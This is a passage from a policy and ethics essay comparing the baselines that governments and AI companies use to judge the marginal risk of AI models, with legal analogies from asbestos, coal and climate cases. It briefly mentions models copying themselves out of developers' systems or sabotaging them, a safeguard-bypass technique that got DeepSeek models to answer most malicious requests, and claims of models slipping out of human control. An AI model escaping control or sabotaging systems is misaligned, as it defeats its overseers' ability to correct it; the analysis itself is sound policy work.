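OpenAI's clause applies only once the company confirms that another developer has already acted. Anthropic's 2024 exception also covered predicted systems, since a competitor only had to be on track to pass the threshold. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite rested partly on a prediction that a developer pausing alone could leave careless developers in charge. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its current definition of marginal risk analysis refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A company can at least point to evidence about a system that already exists,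 but whether the risk from an unbuilt system is unavoidable is the question in dispute.

The difference matters more for states, whose decisions to build may depend largely on what they expect each other to do. Suppose two equally advanced states are each deciding whether to start a dangerous AI programme. The figures are invented:

| World | Annual chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither state starts | 0.9% |
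| One state starts | 1.3% |
| Both states start | 1.5% |

Each state has a rule that it will start only if its programme adds no more than 0.3 points. If a state is certain that the other will hold back, its own programme adds 0.4 points and fails the test. If it is certain that the other will start, the programme adds 0.2 points and passes. If it gives the other a probability *q* of starting, whatever it does itself, its expected addition is

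0.4(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* = 0.4 − 0.2*q* points.

The programme passes the test whenever *q* is at least 50%. If both governments expect restraint, neither starts, and the risk stays at 0.9%. If both expect a race, both start, and the risk rises to 1.5%. The forecasts are correct in both cases. After the race, each government could cite the other's programme as proof that its forecast had been right, although neither programme would have passed the test without the forecasts.

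Publishing an estimate can have the same effect. Suppose the first state reports only 0.2 points because it assumes that the second will start. Officials in the second state had put the chance of a rival programme at 40%, which was too low for their own programme to pass. When they read that the first state's programme meets its limit, they raise that figure to 90%. Their own programme then passes, which makes the first state's assumption come true.

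The formula also treats the rival's decision as independent of one's own. A more realistic estimate needs two probabilities. Say the rival has a 90% chance of starting if the assessed state starts, but only a 30% chance if it holds back. The expected risk is then 1.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.48% with the programme and 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.02% without it. The programme therefore adds 0.46 points. This is more than twice the figure calculated on the assumption that the rival will start regardless, because starting the programme also makes the rival more likely to start.

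A government might instead believe that its lead would discourage the rival from trying. If those two probabilities were reversed, the programme would add only 0.1 points. This disagreement is about how the rival would respond, which no test of either state's AI can settle. Evidence about the rival's past reactions, its budgets and its access to computer chips would be more useful.

Including a rival's programme in the baseline before it starts can understate the risk that a state's own programme adds, even if the rival's is certain to come. Suppose a state starts its programme now and the rival's will begin in two years, whatever the first state does. If the first state's programme adds 0.4 points of risk a year while it is the only one and 0.2 points a year after the rival's begins, it adds roughly 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4 points over five years. Analysts who put the rival in the baseline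 from the first day would report 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 points. The 0.4-point difference comes from the two years in which the state would have the only such programme.

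## Which baselines do governments use?

The United States, China, the UK and the EU appear never to have published a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Some have published probabilities for other disasters, and a few public bodies have sorted AI risks into tiers. Their baselines are easier to find in laws and tests, where a comparison can determine whether a company has to guard its model, admit outside evaluators or report to a regulator.

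### Figures for volcanoes but not for AI

The UK comes closest to a public ranking of disasters. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, July 2026) rates the likelihood and impact of the most serious threats to the country. It covers 95 risks and places each in one of five bands for likelihood and one of five for impact (*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, UK government, 2026). A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has a likelihood of 5–25% and a "catastrophic" impact. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a cyberattack on a water company has the same likelihood but only a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths.

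Officials assess the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but that of malicious acts over two years, because malicious threats change faster. If the chance is the same every year, a likelihood of 5–25% means roughly 1–6% a year for the pandemic and 2.5–13% a year for the cyberattack.

The UK government leaves AI off this grid and classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, such as climate change. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 such risks and says probabilities are less effective for them because they are systemic and enduring. Officials instead used workshops and scenarios, and mapped how the risks affect one another. The entry on AI says that advanced systems might help someone design a biological weapon and that open-source models could help less sophisticated attackers,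 but it gives no likelihood for either.

This choice affects what the register's other figures mean. At every update, the officials responsible for an acute risk, such as a cyberattack, must show how AI and other chronic risks make it worse. The published likelihood is therefore an absolute risk that already includes some contribution from AI, but nobody outside government can tell how much. The likelihood bands are also so wide that AI could raise the chance of an attack from 6% to 24% without moving it to another band.

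Loss of control fits poorly in the chronic category, since it could happen suddenly. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include it. Dan Jarvis (2026), in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the science department has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis gave no likelihood, and the July guide still listed AI as chronic. The public register is a version of a classified assessment, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), so an unpublished figure may exist. The plan describes AI's risks without numbers and concentrates on the economy, jobs and social trust.

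In the United States, a 2022 law required the government to assess six global threats, including AI, over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the work from a research centre that RAND runs. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, gave figures for several threats but not for AI:

| Threat | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid about 300 metres across | Once in about 100,000 years |
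| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates range from negligible to more than 80% |
| Catastrophe enabled by AI | "Deeply uncertain" |

The row on nuclear war suggests that uncertainty alone doesn't stop assessors from publishing numerical estimates. For AI, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling, and they couldn't say with any confidence how much the risk would change over the next decade. They could estimate neither the total risk nor the change in it, although the usual argument for marginal risk is that a difference is easier to estimate than a total.

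Adding up the six threats on their list would also count some of the risk twice. They write that one of AI's most significant consequences is that it amplifies the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which the list includes as separate threats. The UK government similarly judged in *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks by 2025 than to create wholly new ones. "Amplify" implies a comparison with a world without AI, but neither assessment quantifies the risk in that world.

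The RAND assessment doesn't necessarily reflect the department's policy, and *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a more recent British report on advanced AI from the Government Office for Science, is explicitly not a statement of policy.

### European Union: acceptable, similar or already downloadable

The EU leaves most of the estimating to companies. Its AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it ties to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This baseline moves, because a model that stays the same can fall behind the most advanced ones. The Act also sets a fixed threshold by presuming that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

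Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains three different comparisons.

The main test is whether a model's risks are acceptable. A company defines measurable tiers for each risk, usually based on what a model can do, and explains why a model below a given tier is safe enough. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company then adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. If any single risk or the overall risk is unacceptable, the company may not continue developing, selling or using the model until it fixes the problem.

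This resembles a limit on absolute risk, but each company sets its own limit, and the code doesn't name a baseline even though it describes the main dangers in comparative terms. For example, the risk from biological weapons includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. A model may lower the barriers a great deal compared with textbooks but not at all compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The code suggests that companies study the abilities of other models on the market, so using those models as the baseline is a plausible reading.

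The next comparison is with a "safe reference model". A model qualifies as a reference for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or its developer has fully assessed it, found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The company making the comparison knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the company's own models, and for others only if the company has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.
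- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

A new model is "similarly safe or safer" if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference in its design or safeguards would materially increase the risk. The company may disregard a small gain in ability that doesn't materially raise the risk. It must leave a wide margin for what it doesn't know about the reference model.

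A company with such a model still has to assess it in full and find its risks acceptable. But it doesn't have to use independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the company can also skip the updates it would otherwise send the AI Office every six months on its most capable models. If the reference model later proves unsafe, the company has six months to find another or carry out the duties it skipped.

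These conditions largely prevent a company from using a competitor's model as its baseline. OpenAI can't use a closed Google model as a reference unless Google shares the weights and everything else needed for an assessment. OpenAI could use its own o3, which it released in April 2025, without first running the code's full assessment on it.

The conditions still allow small changes to accumulate. Once a company has assessed a similarly safe model and reported it to the AI Office, it can use that model as the reference for the next one. Several generations, each slightly more capable than the last, could then go without an outside evaluation. Each model must still pass the test of acceptability, which limits the total change, but the company performs that test itself.

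The third comparison, with downloadable models, is much simpler. A company normally has to protect its model's weights, but the code lifts this duty if the model's abilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The downloadable model doesn't have to be safe or assessed. For example, a Chinese model that its developer never reported to the AI Office can exempt a European company from protecting the weights of a weaker model, even though the Chinese model can't be a safe reference.

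The exemption makes sense for theft, but the same duties also cover attempts by a model to copy itself out of the company's computers or sabotage its systems, with measures such as running models in isolated environments. The availability of a downloadable model doesn't make such an escape less dangerous. An exempt company must still keep the risk of losing control acceptable and use suitable safeguards, but it no longer has to take the specific security measures.

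The exemption also depends on the meaning of "inferior", since a model with a lower overall score can still be better at something dangerous. A cautious reading would exempt only models that are worse in every dangerous respect, but the code doesn't state this explicitly. A model can also become exempt without changing. A company might have to guard its weights in September and be free to stop in December because a competitor published a stronger model.

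### United States: three baselines under one flag

American officials used marginal risk early, in the dispute over open weights. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which assessed the risks and benefits that open weights add to those of closed models and other existing technologies. The NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time didn't justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government watch for signs that this had changed.

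The NTIA wrote that its marginal-risk method helps to avoid rules that are stricter for open models than for equally risky alternatives, but it cautioned that the existence of one unsafe system doesn't make it wise to release another. The report is now mainly of historical interest because its evidence came from models far weaker than GLM-5.3.

California chose a different baseline in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's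 control.

California's definition leaves out the risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large, general-purpose AI model). If a library book explains how to culture a bacterium, the law doesn't count the risk from a chatbot repeating that explanation, but the exclusion doesn't apply if the only other source is a downloadable model. California therefore uses something close to a no-AI baseline for information, and a developer can't escape the definition by showing that Kimi or GLM already provides the same information.

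This baseline will be harder to apply as more of the web comes from language models. Suppose a chatbot works out a dangerous procedure and somebody posts it on a public website. A developer could argue that the website is now a source other than a foundation model. If that argument succeeded, the no-AI baseline would gradually include more AI output. To reject it, a court would have to trace where the text came from, which is often impossible.

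The exclusion also covers only information, not a model that breaks into a power company by itself or escapes its developer. In these cases, the law's test is whether the model contributed materially to the harm, but the law doesn't specify a baseline for comparison.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a more absolute test. It would have forbidden a large developer to release a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The test didn't include how much the model added to existing risk. The rules on blame did include a counterfactual. If another person used the model to do the harm, the developer would be responsible only if its conduct was a substantial factor and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm. Governor Kathy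 Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

U.S. federal testers compare Chinese models with American ones. CAISI, part of the standards institute NIST, published its first evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". NIST reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

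Later evaluations kept this frame and also recorded how quickly Chinese developers were improving. CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released that November, but still behind the leading American models. CAISI later estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind, because across nine benchmarks in five areas it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025 (Digital Today, 2026). V4 Pro also scored about 200 points higher than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on CAISI's scale, which means it had about three times the odds of solving a task.

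These comparisons measure who is ahead and whose safeguards are weaker, not how much risk a model adds. To estimate how much V4 Pro added, CAISI would have to compare it with the best models that criminals could already use, including American open-weight models.

A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that the risks increase as the models become more capable. It compares this to the case of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese telecoms companies whose cheap equipment American carriers kept buying after Congress issued a warning in 2012. The report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

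That remedy shows that the committee was concerned about reliance on Chinese models rather than misuse. Replacing a Chinese open-weight model with an American one would make businesses less dependent on a rival state and might reduce their risk of hidden flaws. It would make little difference to the risk of misuse, because a hacker could download the American model just as easily. If the American model were stronger, that risk could increase.

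### United Kingdom: experts, beginners and the best closed models

The UK has no law comparable to California's, so the best evidence of its baselines comes from AISI. According to the UK government's analysis of chronic risks, the institute tests advanced systems and advises the government on the results. AISI uses several comparisons, depending on the question.

One baseline is human skill. The UK's AI Security Institute grades hacking tasks by the experience a person would need, from apprentice to expert. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. Human skill works well as a fixed baseline because an apprentice-level task stays the same from year to year. It doesn't directly measure risk, though, because defenders most need to know how many people with bad intentions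 previously lacked that skill.

For biology, AISI also studies how much models help beginners who would otherwise rely on the internet, which is the no-AI comparison that the uplift trials use. It measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

AISI doesn't combine these comparisons into one estimate of national risk, which helps readers see each baseline separately. But its findings only inform ministers and companies, who may or may not act on them, whereas in the EU, finding a model inferior to a downloadable one removes a duty.

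### China: graded risks and a dispute about ability

China's main official document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national cybersecurity body published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It covers loss of control of AI and the misuse of AI in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns that open-source models can pass their flaws on to other products and make it easier for criminals to build harmful ones. The framework proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

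The Chinese framework's grades don't depend on what rivals have built. A model in a power station would rank above the same model in a video game because a failure there would do more harm. Widespread use also raises a model's grade. This is almost the reverse of an open-weight baseline, under which a new model looks less dangerous if existing open models are widespread.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, wrote a more precise scheme with Concordia AI, which also co-wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai. Their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger. The yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. The red line marks an intolerable risk and requires developers to suspend work or withdraw the model.

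The laboratory then applied the thresholds to leading Chinese and foreign models. In July 2025 it reported that none had crossed a red line or reached the yellow line for hacking. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and it couldn't rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. Few public bodies have published anything like a risk tier for AI. Because the lines are fixed, a model doesn't move back to green when a competitor releases a more dangerous one. The 2025 results for hacking are certainly out of date, given what Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do a year later.

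Chinese commentators also disagree with one another about how near the danger is. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that a runaway increase in AI's intelligence could threaten humanity's survival. But Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, has doubted that Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks American companies debate.

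Xu's doubt is hard to maintain for hacking now that a Chinese model has completed a long simulated attack. It is more plausible for dangers that only the most advanced systems would create, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. But the doubt is only about China's own systems, and an American system that escaped control could harm people in China however advanced Chinese AI was. Xu and *Qiushi* could therefore both be right, since Xu's doubt is about the risk China adds and *Qiushi* was describing the risk it faces.

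### Baseline, fact or priority?

A hypothetical example shows how much the baseline alone can matter. A closed model that is slightly weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro in every respect can explain a difficult step in making a toxin. Kimi explains the step just as well, but no book or website does. Everyone in the example agrees on these facts.

These baselines lead to different but compatible conclusions about the same model. Under California's law, the exclusion for public information doesn't apply, because the only other source of the information is a foundation model. Under the EU's code, the company doesn't have to protect the model's weights, but it must still show that the risk is acceptable. Under the NTIA's 2024 method, the model probably adds almost no risk. On CAISI's scale, it would be a few months behind the best American models.

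Governments also disagree about facts, and the two kinds of disagreement can hide each other. Suppose that one government thinks the annual risk of catastrophe is 1.4%, and would be 0.9% with only today's open-weight models. It reports that newer systems add 0.5 points. A second government thinks the risk is only 1.0%, and would be 0.7% with open-weight models alone and 0.3% without AI. It uses the no-AI baseline and reports 0.7 points. (All the figures are invented.)

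The second government looks more worried, although it believes the world is safer. If it also used the open-weight baseline, it would report 0.3 points, 0.2 less than the first government. Its choice of baseline adds 0.4 points, which more than offsets that difference. A negotiator who saw only the published figures would misjudge which government to persuade and what to persuade it of.

American and Chinese estimates of the gap between the two countries' AI may differ partly because they use different units. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3%, while CAISI estimated a gap of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both could be true, because when test scores are close to the maximum, two models can differ by a few per cent even though the better one makes half as many mistakes. The dates also differ, since CAISI tested V4 Pro in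 April and the newspaper wrote in October. To find out whether the two sides disagree, someone would have to give both countries' models the same tests on the same day.

Agreeing on a baseline would do least to remove differences in priorities. Much of the British entry on AI is about bias, jobs and fraud, while the House committee worries about dependence on Chinese suppliers. A shared baseline would make their figures for a biological attack comparable, but it wouldn't settle whether such an attack matters more than these other concerns.

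The official comparisons differ both in the baseline and in what happens as a result:

| Instrument | Baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register | None: absolute likelihood, with AI's share hidden inside other risks | Guides emergency planning |
| RAND assessment for the US government | None: no likelihood for AI | Advice only |
| EU code, main test | None named: the company sets its own limit | No release until the risk is acceptable |
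| EU code, "similarly safe or safer" | An assessed model, or one from before July 2025 | No compulsory outside evaluation, and less reporting |
| EU code, security exemption | Any stronger downloadable model | No duty to follow the code's security measures |
| NTIA report, 2024 | Closed models and other existing technology | Advice against restricting open weights at that time |
| California's SB 53 | For information, public sources other than foundation models | Excluded information doesn't count as catastrophic risk |
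| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | None: "unreasonable risk" | Would have forbidden release |
| CAISI's evaluations | Leading American models | Published findings, with no automatic legal effect |
| AISI's tests | Human skill, beginners with the internet, or the best closed models | Advice to government and companies |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | None: grades by use, ability and spread | Guides how strictly to manage a system |
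| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's framework | Fixed yellow and red lines | Stronger safeguards past yellow, suspension past red |

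## Does it matter that someone else would impose the risk anyway?

A state that uses a rival baseline doesn't count the risk that its rivals would create anyway. The resulting figure may be an accurate estimate of how little the state could reduce the risk by stopping. Concluding that the state bears little responsibility for the danger, or that it may go ahead, requires a further argument. Philosophers have debated that argument for decades, and courts have ruled on versions of it in disputes about asbestos, coal mines and national emissions.

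### The scientist who takes the job

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the country shouldn't pay for such research but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Few people would accept this defence from a hired assassin, but Glover thinks it is very hard to challenge, especially for anyone who believes that only differences in consequences should decide moral choices.

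A related defence is that one's contribution is too small to matter. In Glover's example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no single bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover's answer is the Principle of Divisibility, under which each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, whether or not anyone can notice that share.

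The principle works for harms that come in degrees, such as hunger. It doesn't work for outcomes with an absolute threshold, such as an election, where a vote either changes the winner or changes nothing. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) handles many such cases with probabilities. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens after every 25th purchase. A customer who doesn't know whether their purchase will trigger an order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, an expected harm of one chicken's death. A state that is 90% sure its rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway is in a similar position, because it is still responsible for the 10% chance that the catastrophe would not otherwise have happened.

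The remaining case is one in which the state is certain that someone else would impose the risk anyway. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. In this example, the victim would have lived if neither person had fired. To exclude bystanders, Parfit counts only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

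In the earlier two-state example, 0.1 points of risk would disappear only if both states withdrew, and a rival baseline assigned that risk to neither of them. On Parfit's view, both could be acting wrongly by sustaining it.

### When holding back protects nobody

The case for the discount is strongest when the outcome really is fixed. Suppose a rival has finished a dangerous system and will switch it on next month whatever anyone does. A state that refuses to build an equivalent saves no lives. Like a company that pauses alone, it may also lose influence to less careful rivals.

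The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist, dislikes biological weapons but knows that if he turns down a job developing them, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought it a mistake to treat this as only a comparison of results, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. This argument is more persuasive for George than for a government, whose citizens can reasonably expect it to care more about their safety than about whether it imposes the risk itself.

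If the facts are as described, the state has a good reason to go ahead. But it needs to be right that the rival will proceed regardless, that the rival's system would do the same harm, and that the state's own participation would improve something. Parfit's shooters don't meet the last condition, because a second bullet doesn't help the victim.

People also have an interest in believing that their actions make no difference, even when they do. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, describes the worry that people would use bad arguments of this kind to rationalise terrible behaviour. Glover discusses one response, which is to keep the idea "esoteric", known only to a few. A government that publishes its risk estimate can't do that, because its rival can read the argument and copy it.

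### Two employers and one disease

In English law, an injured person must normally show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongdoing. This "but for" test takes everyone else's conduct as given, as a rival baseline does.

The test worked badly for workers with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer almost always caused by asbestos. In a typical case, a worker had breathed asbestos dust while working for two employers that had both broken their duty to prevent this. Medical science couldn't show which employer's dust had caused the disease, so the worker couldn't prove the case against either. The Court of Appeal therefore rejected the claims, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed them in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002).

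The British Asbestos Newsletter quotes a central reason from the judgment, which is that an employer could otherwise "obtain complete immunity" against mesothelioma claims by hiring only people who had already breathed too much asbestos elsewhere. The judge accepted that the new rule might be unfair to an employer whose dust had done no harm, but thought it much more unfair to leave the victim with nothing. A developer that releases only what its rivals have already released resembles the employer who hires only exposed workers, since its defence also depends on what others did first.

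Instead of applying the "but for" test, the judges asked whether the employer had materially increased the risk. The UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) shows how low that standard can be. The employer had raised a worker's exposure by only 18% above what she would have breathed in ordinary air. It argued that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled her exposure, since only then would its dust have been the more likely cause. The court held it liable, even though the chance that its dust caused the disease was only 18/118, or about 15%, if risk is proportional to exposure.

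Judges and Parliament disagreed about how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the majority in the House of Lords divided the damages among those responsible. This resembles the Shapley value, which also gives each contributor a share. Law Gazette's *Damages in an indivisible injury case* explains that the majority thought fairness required the employers to share the cost because they were liable only for the fact that they *might* have caused the disease. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma in the same year, and a victim can now recover the full sum from any one of the responsible employers, even if others are bankrupt or impossible to find.

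The asbestos rule in *Fairchild* deals with uncertainty about who caused the harm, and Parfit's case has no such uncertainty. In *Fairchild* nobody knew whose dust had caused the disease, whereas Parfit's shooters each fired a bullet that was certain to kill. The worry that everyone involved would escape responsibility applies to both cases. The rule also takes a defence away only from employers who had already broken a duty, so it doesn't settle who counts as a wrongdoer.

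### Would somebody else dig up the coal?

Coal companies and governments have often argued that a mine adds nothing to climate change because another mine would supply the same coal. The US Bureau of Land Management used this argument to conclude that refusing four coal leases in Wyoming would not reduce national emissions. The leases would prolong the life of two mines that produced about a fifth of the country's coal.

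In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the "perfect substitution assumption" that other mines would replace any coal left unmined. The Bureau had offered no evidence that other mines could supply the missing 230 million tons a year at a similar price. The judges also found the assumption irrational, because a smaller supply raises the price of coal and power companies burn less when the price rises. The Bureau had also written that the replacement coal would cost more. A government forecast it relied on included a scenario in which a 52% higher coal price in 2030 cut consumption by 16%.

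A prediction that others would fully replace a source of harm can be nearly correct and still miss a large effect. The coal from the leases would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. If other mines replaced 95% of that coal with similar coal, refusing the leases would still prevent about 19 million tons of emissions a year.

The ruling was a limited win for the environmental groups. A lower court had upheld the leases, and the Tenth Circuit left them in force while ordering the Bureau to redo its analysis. Under the statute, an agency may choose the more harmful option if it discloses rational reasons, so the Bureau could still allow the coal to be mined once it had accounted honestly for the emissions.

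The New South Wales Land and Environment Court (2019) in Australia refused permission for a new mine that would have produced coal for steelmaking. The company, Gloucester Resources, had argued that if the mine didn't open, investors would develop mines in countries such as India and Indonesia instead. It said emissions might even rise, because Australian mines operate to higher environmental standards. This argument is similar to the warning that a more reckless AI developer would take over.

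Chief Judge Brian Preston found neither prediction proved. Other countries might follow Australia and refuse new mines, and nobody had shown that their coal could compete on price. The experts agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand. If they did, production would not need to move to dirtier mines abroad, but much of the same pollution would still happen, which weakens the ruling.

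Preston also objected to the argument's logic, writing that an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a "hypothetical and uncertain alternative development" might cause the same impact. This goes further than demanding better evidence, but the wording leaves open what a court should do if the alternative is certain. Climate change was only an additional reason for refusing the mine, which Preston would have refused for its effects on planning, the landscape and the community alone.

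Earlier Australian decisions had gone the opposite way. *Gloucester Resources case*, a legal commentary on the ruling, lists disputes from 2005 to 2018 in which the national government, the Federal Court or Queensland courts accepted some form of the substitution argument, including cases about the Carmichael, Alpha and Wandoan mines. The commentary calls the argument the "drug dealers defence". Gloucester Resources dropped its plan to appeal, so no higher court reviewed Preston's reasoning in that case. A state planning commission adopted similar reasoning when it refused another large mine later in 2019.

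### A drop in the ocean

The Dutch government used the argument from smallness when Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued it for doing too little about climate change. The government said Dutch emissions were a tiny part of the world's total and that it couldn't solve the problem alone. In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

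One of the court's reasons was that if a country could excuse itself by pointing to its small share, or to other countries' failures, every country could escape its part of the duty. Refusing the excuse gives the best chance that all of them will contribute. The asbestos judgment relied on a similar idea, that the law shouldn't let a wrongdoer escape because others have done wrong too.

The court's other reason was that the world can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide before warming passes a given level, and every cut leaves more of that amount unused. The court concluded that "no reduction is negligible". The government had also predicted that Dutch cuts would let other European countries emit more, or drive companies abroad. The appeal court had already rejected both predictions, because the government couldn't assume that other countries would do less and had no evidence that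 companies would leave.

The International Court of Justice addressed the same problem between states in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It said an injured state may hold each state that broke its obligations responsible separately, without bringing claims against all the others. The wrongful act is the breach of an obligation, not the emissions themselves. A state may be in breach, for example, if it fails to regulate private companies' emissions with due care.

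The court held that a state can be responsible for a breach whether or not anyone proves that the breach caused harm, but an injured state that wants compensation must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link. It left the existence of that link to be decided case by case, rejecting both the argument by some governments that it was impossible to prove for climate change and the argument by others that it should be presumed. Foster (2025), a law professor, reads the opinion as outlining a way to prove causation. Advisory opinions don't bind states, but this one gives little support to a government that treats the number of other polluters as a complete defence.

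### A prediction and an excuse

These cases support a distinction between two uses of the substitution argument. One is to predict what others will do if one actor stops. Evidence can show how far that prediction is right, and the courts in the coal cases asked for such evidence. The other is to excuse an actor's own contribution on the ground that others would have made it. The Dutch judges rejected that excuse, and Preston rejected it at least where the alternative was uncertain.

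Companies' safety frameworks can mix predictions about risk with excuses for imposing it. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI justifies its clause on competitors by saying that a careless rival would "limit the degree" to which OpenAI could reduce risk. This is a testable prediction about how much its safeguards reduce risk. OpenAI would be making an excuse if its model helped an attacker and the company replied that the help didn't matter because another model would have given it.

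A government that relies on a rival baseline should therefore have to prove its prediction. It would also need to estimate how much of the risk would disappear if it stopped its programme, which the Bureau failed to do for coal. With that evidence, the government could fairly say how much its restraint would reduce the risk. That estimate wouldn't show that the programme was acceptable, or that the government owed nothing to the victims of a disaster.

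### Where AI differs from coal and asbestos

The asbestos comparison fits misuse best. An attacker might use several models, and investigators might never learn which one gave the decisive help. Under a strict "but for" test, every developer could escape liability, as both employers nearly did. But compensation comes after the harm, and after the worst AI catastrophes there may be no court left to award it. The coal cases are a better guide for those catastrophes, because the judges were reviewing permission for projects that could still be stopped.

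The Dutch court's point about small reductions also applies to loss of control, because each AI system adds its own danger, much as each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming. It applies less well to misuse, because attackers may use another model if one is unavailable.

Proof is also harder for AI than for coal. The Bureau could have used coal prices, records and a government computer model, but nothing comparable predicts how a rival's AI programme would respond to restraint. Judges may also be reluctant to question such forecasts. In 1983 the US Supreme Court accepted a nuclear regulator's assumption that stored waste would never leak, partly because the question lay "at the frontiers of science", and the Tenth Circuit had to distinguish its case from that ruling. A government could claim the same deference for its forecast of a rival's AI, and keep the supporting intelligence secret.

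The climate rulings also relied on legal duties that have no established equivalent for AI. States have signed climate treaties since 1992, and the Dutch case used human rights law and international targets. No comparable treaty limits the danger a country's AI may create. The International Court of Justice also relied on a general duty to prevent significant harm across borders, which lawyers might try to extend to AI. Until a court accepts this or states agree on a new duty, rejecting the argument that someone else would impose the risk anyway has limited legal effect, because the country may not have breached any duty.

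Falling behind also has more serious consequences in AI. A mining company that loses business to a foreign mine loses money, while a state whose rival gains much better AI may fear for its security. The argument about a more dangerous rival is therefore stronger for AI than it was for coal. The higher stakes don't make the prediction true, though, and the fear gives officials another motive to believe it without enough evidence.

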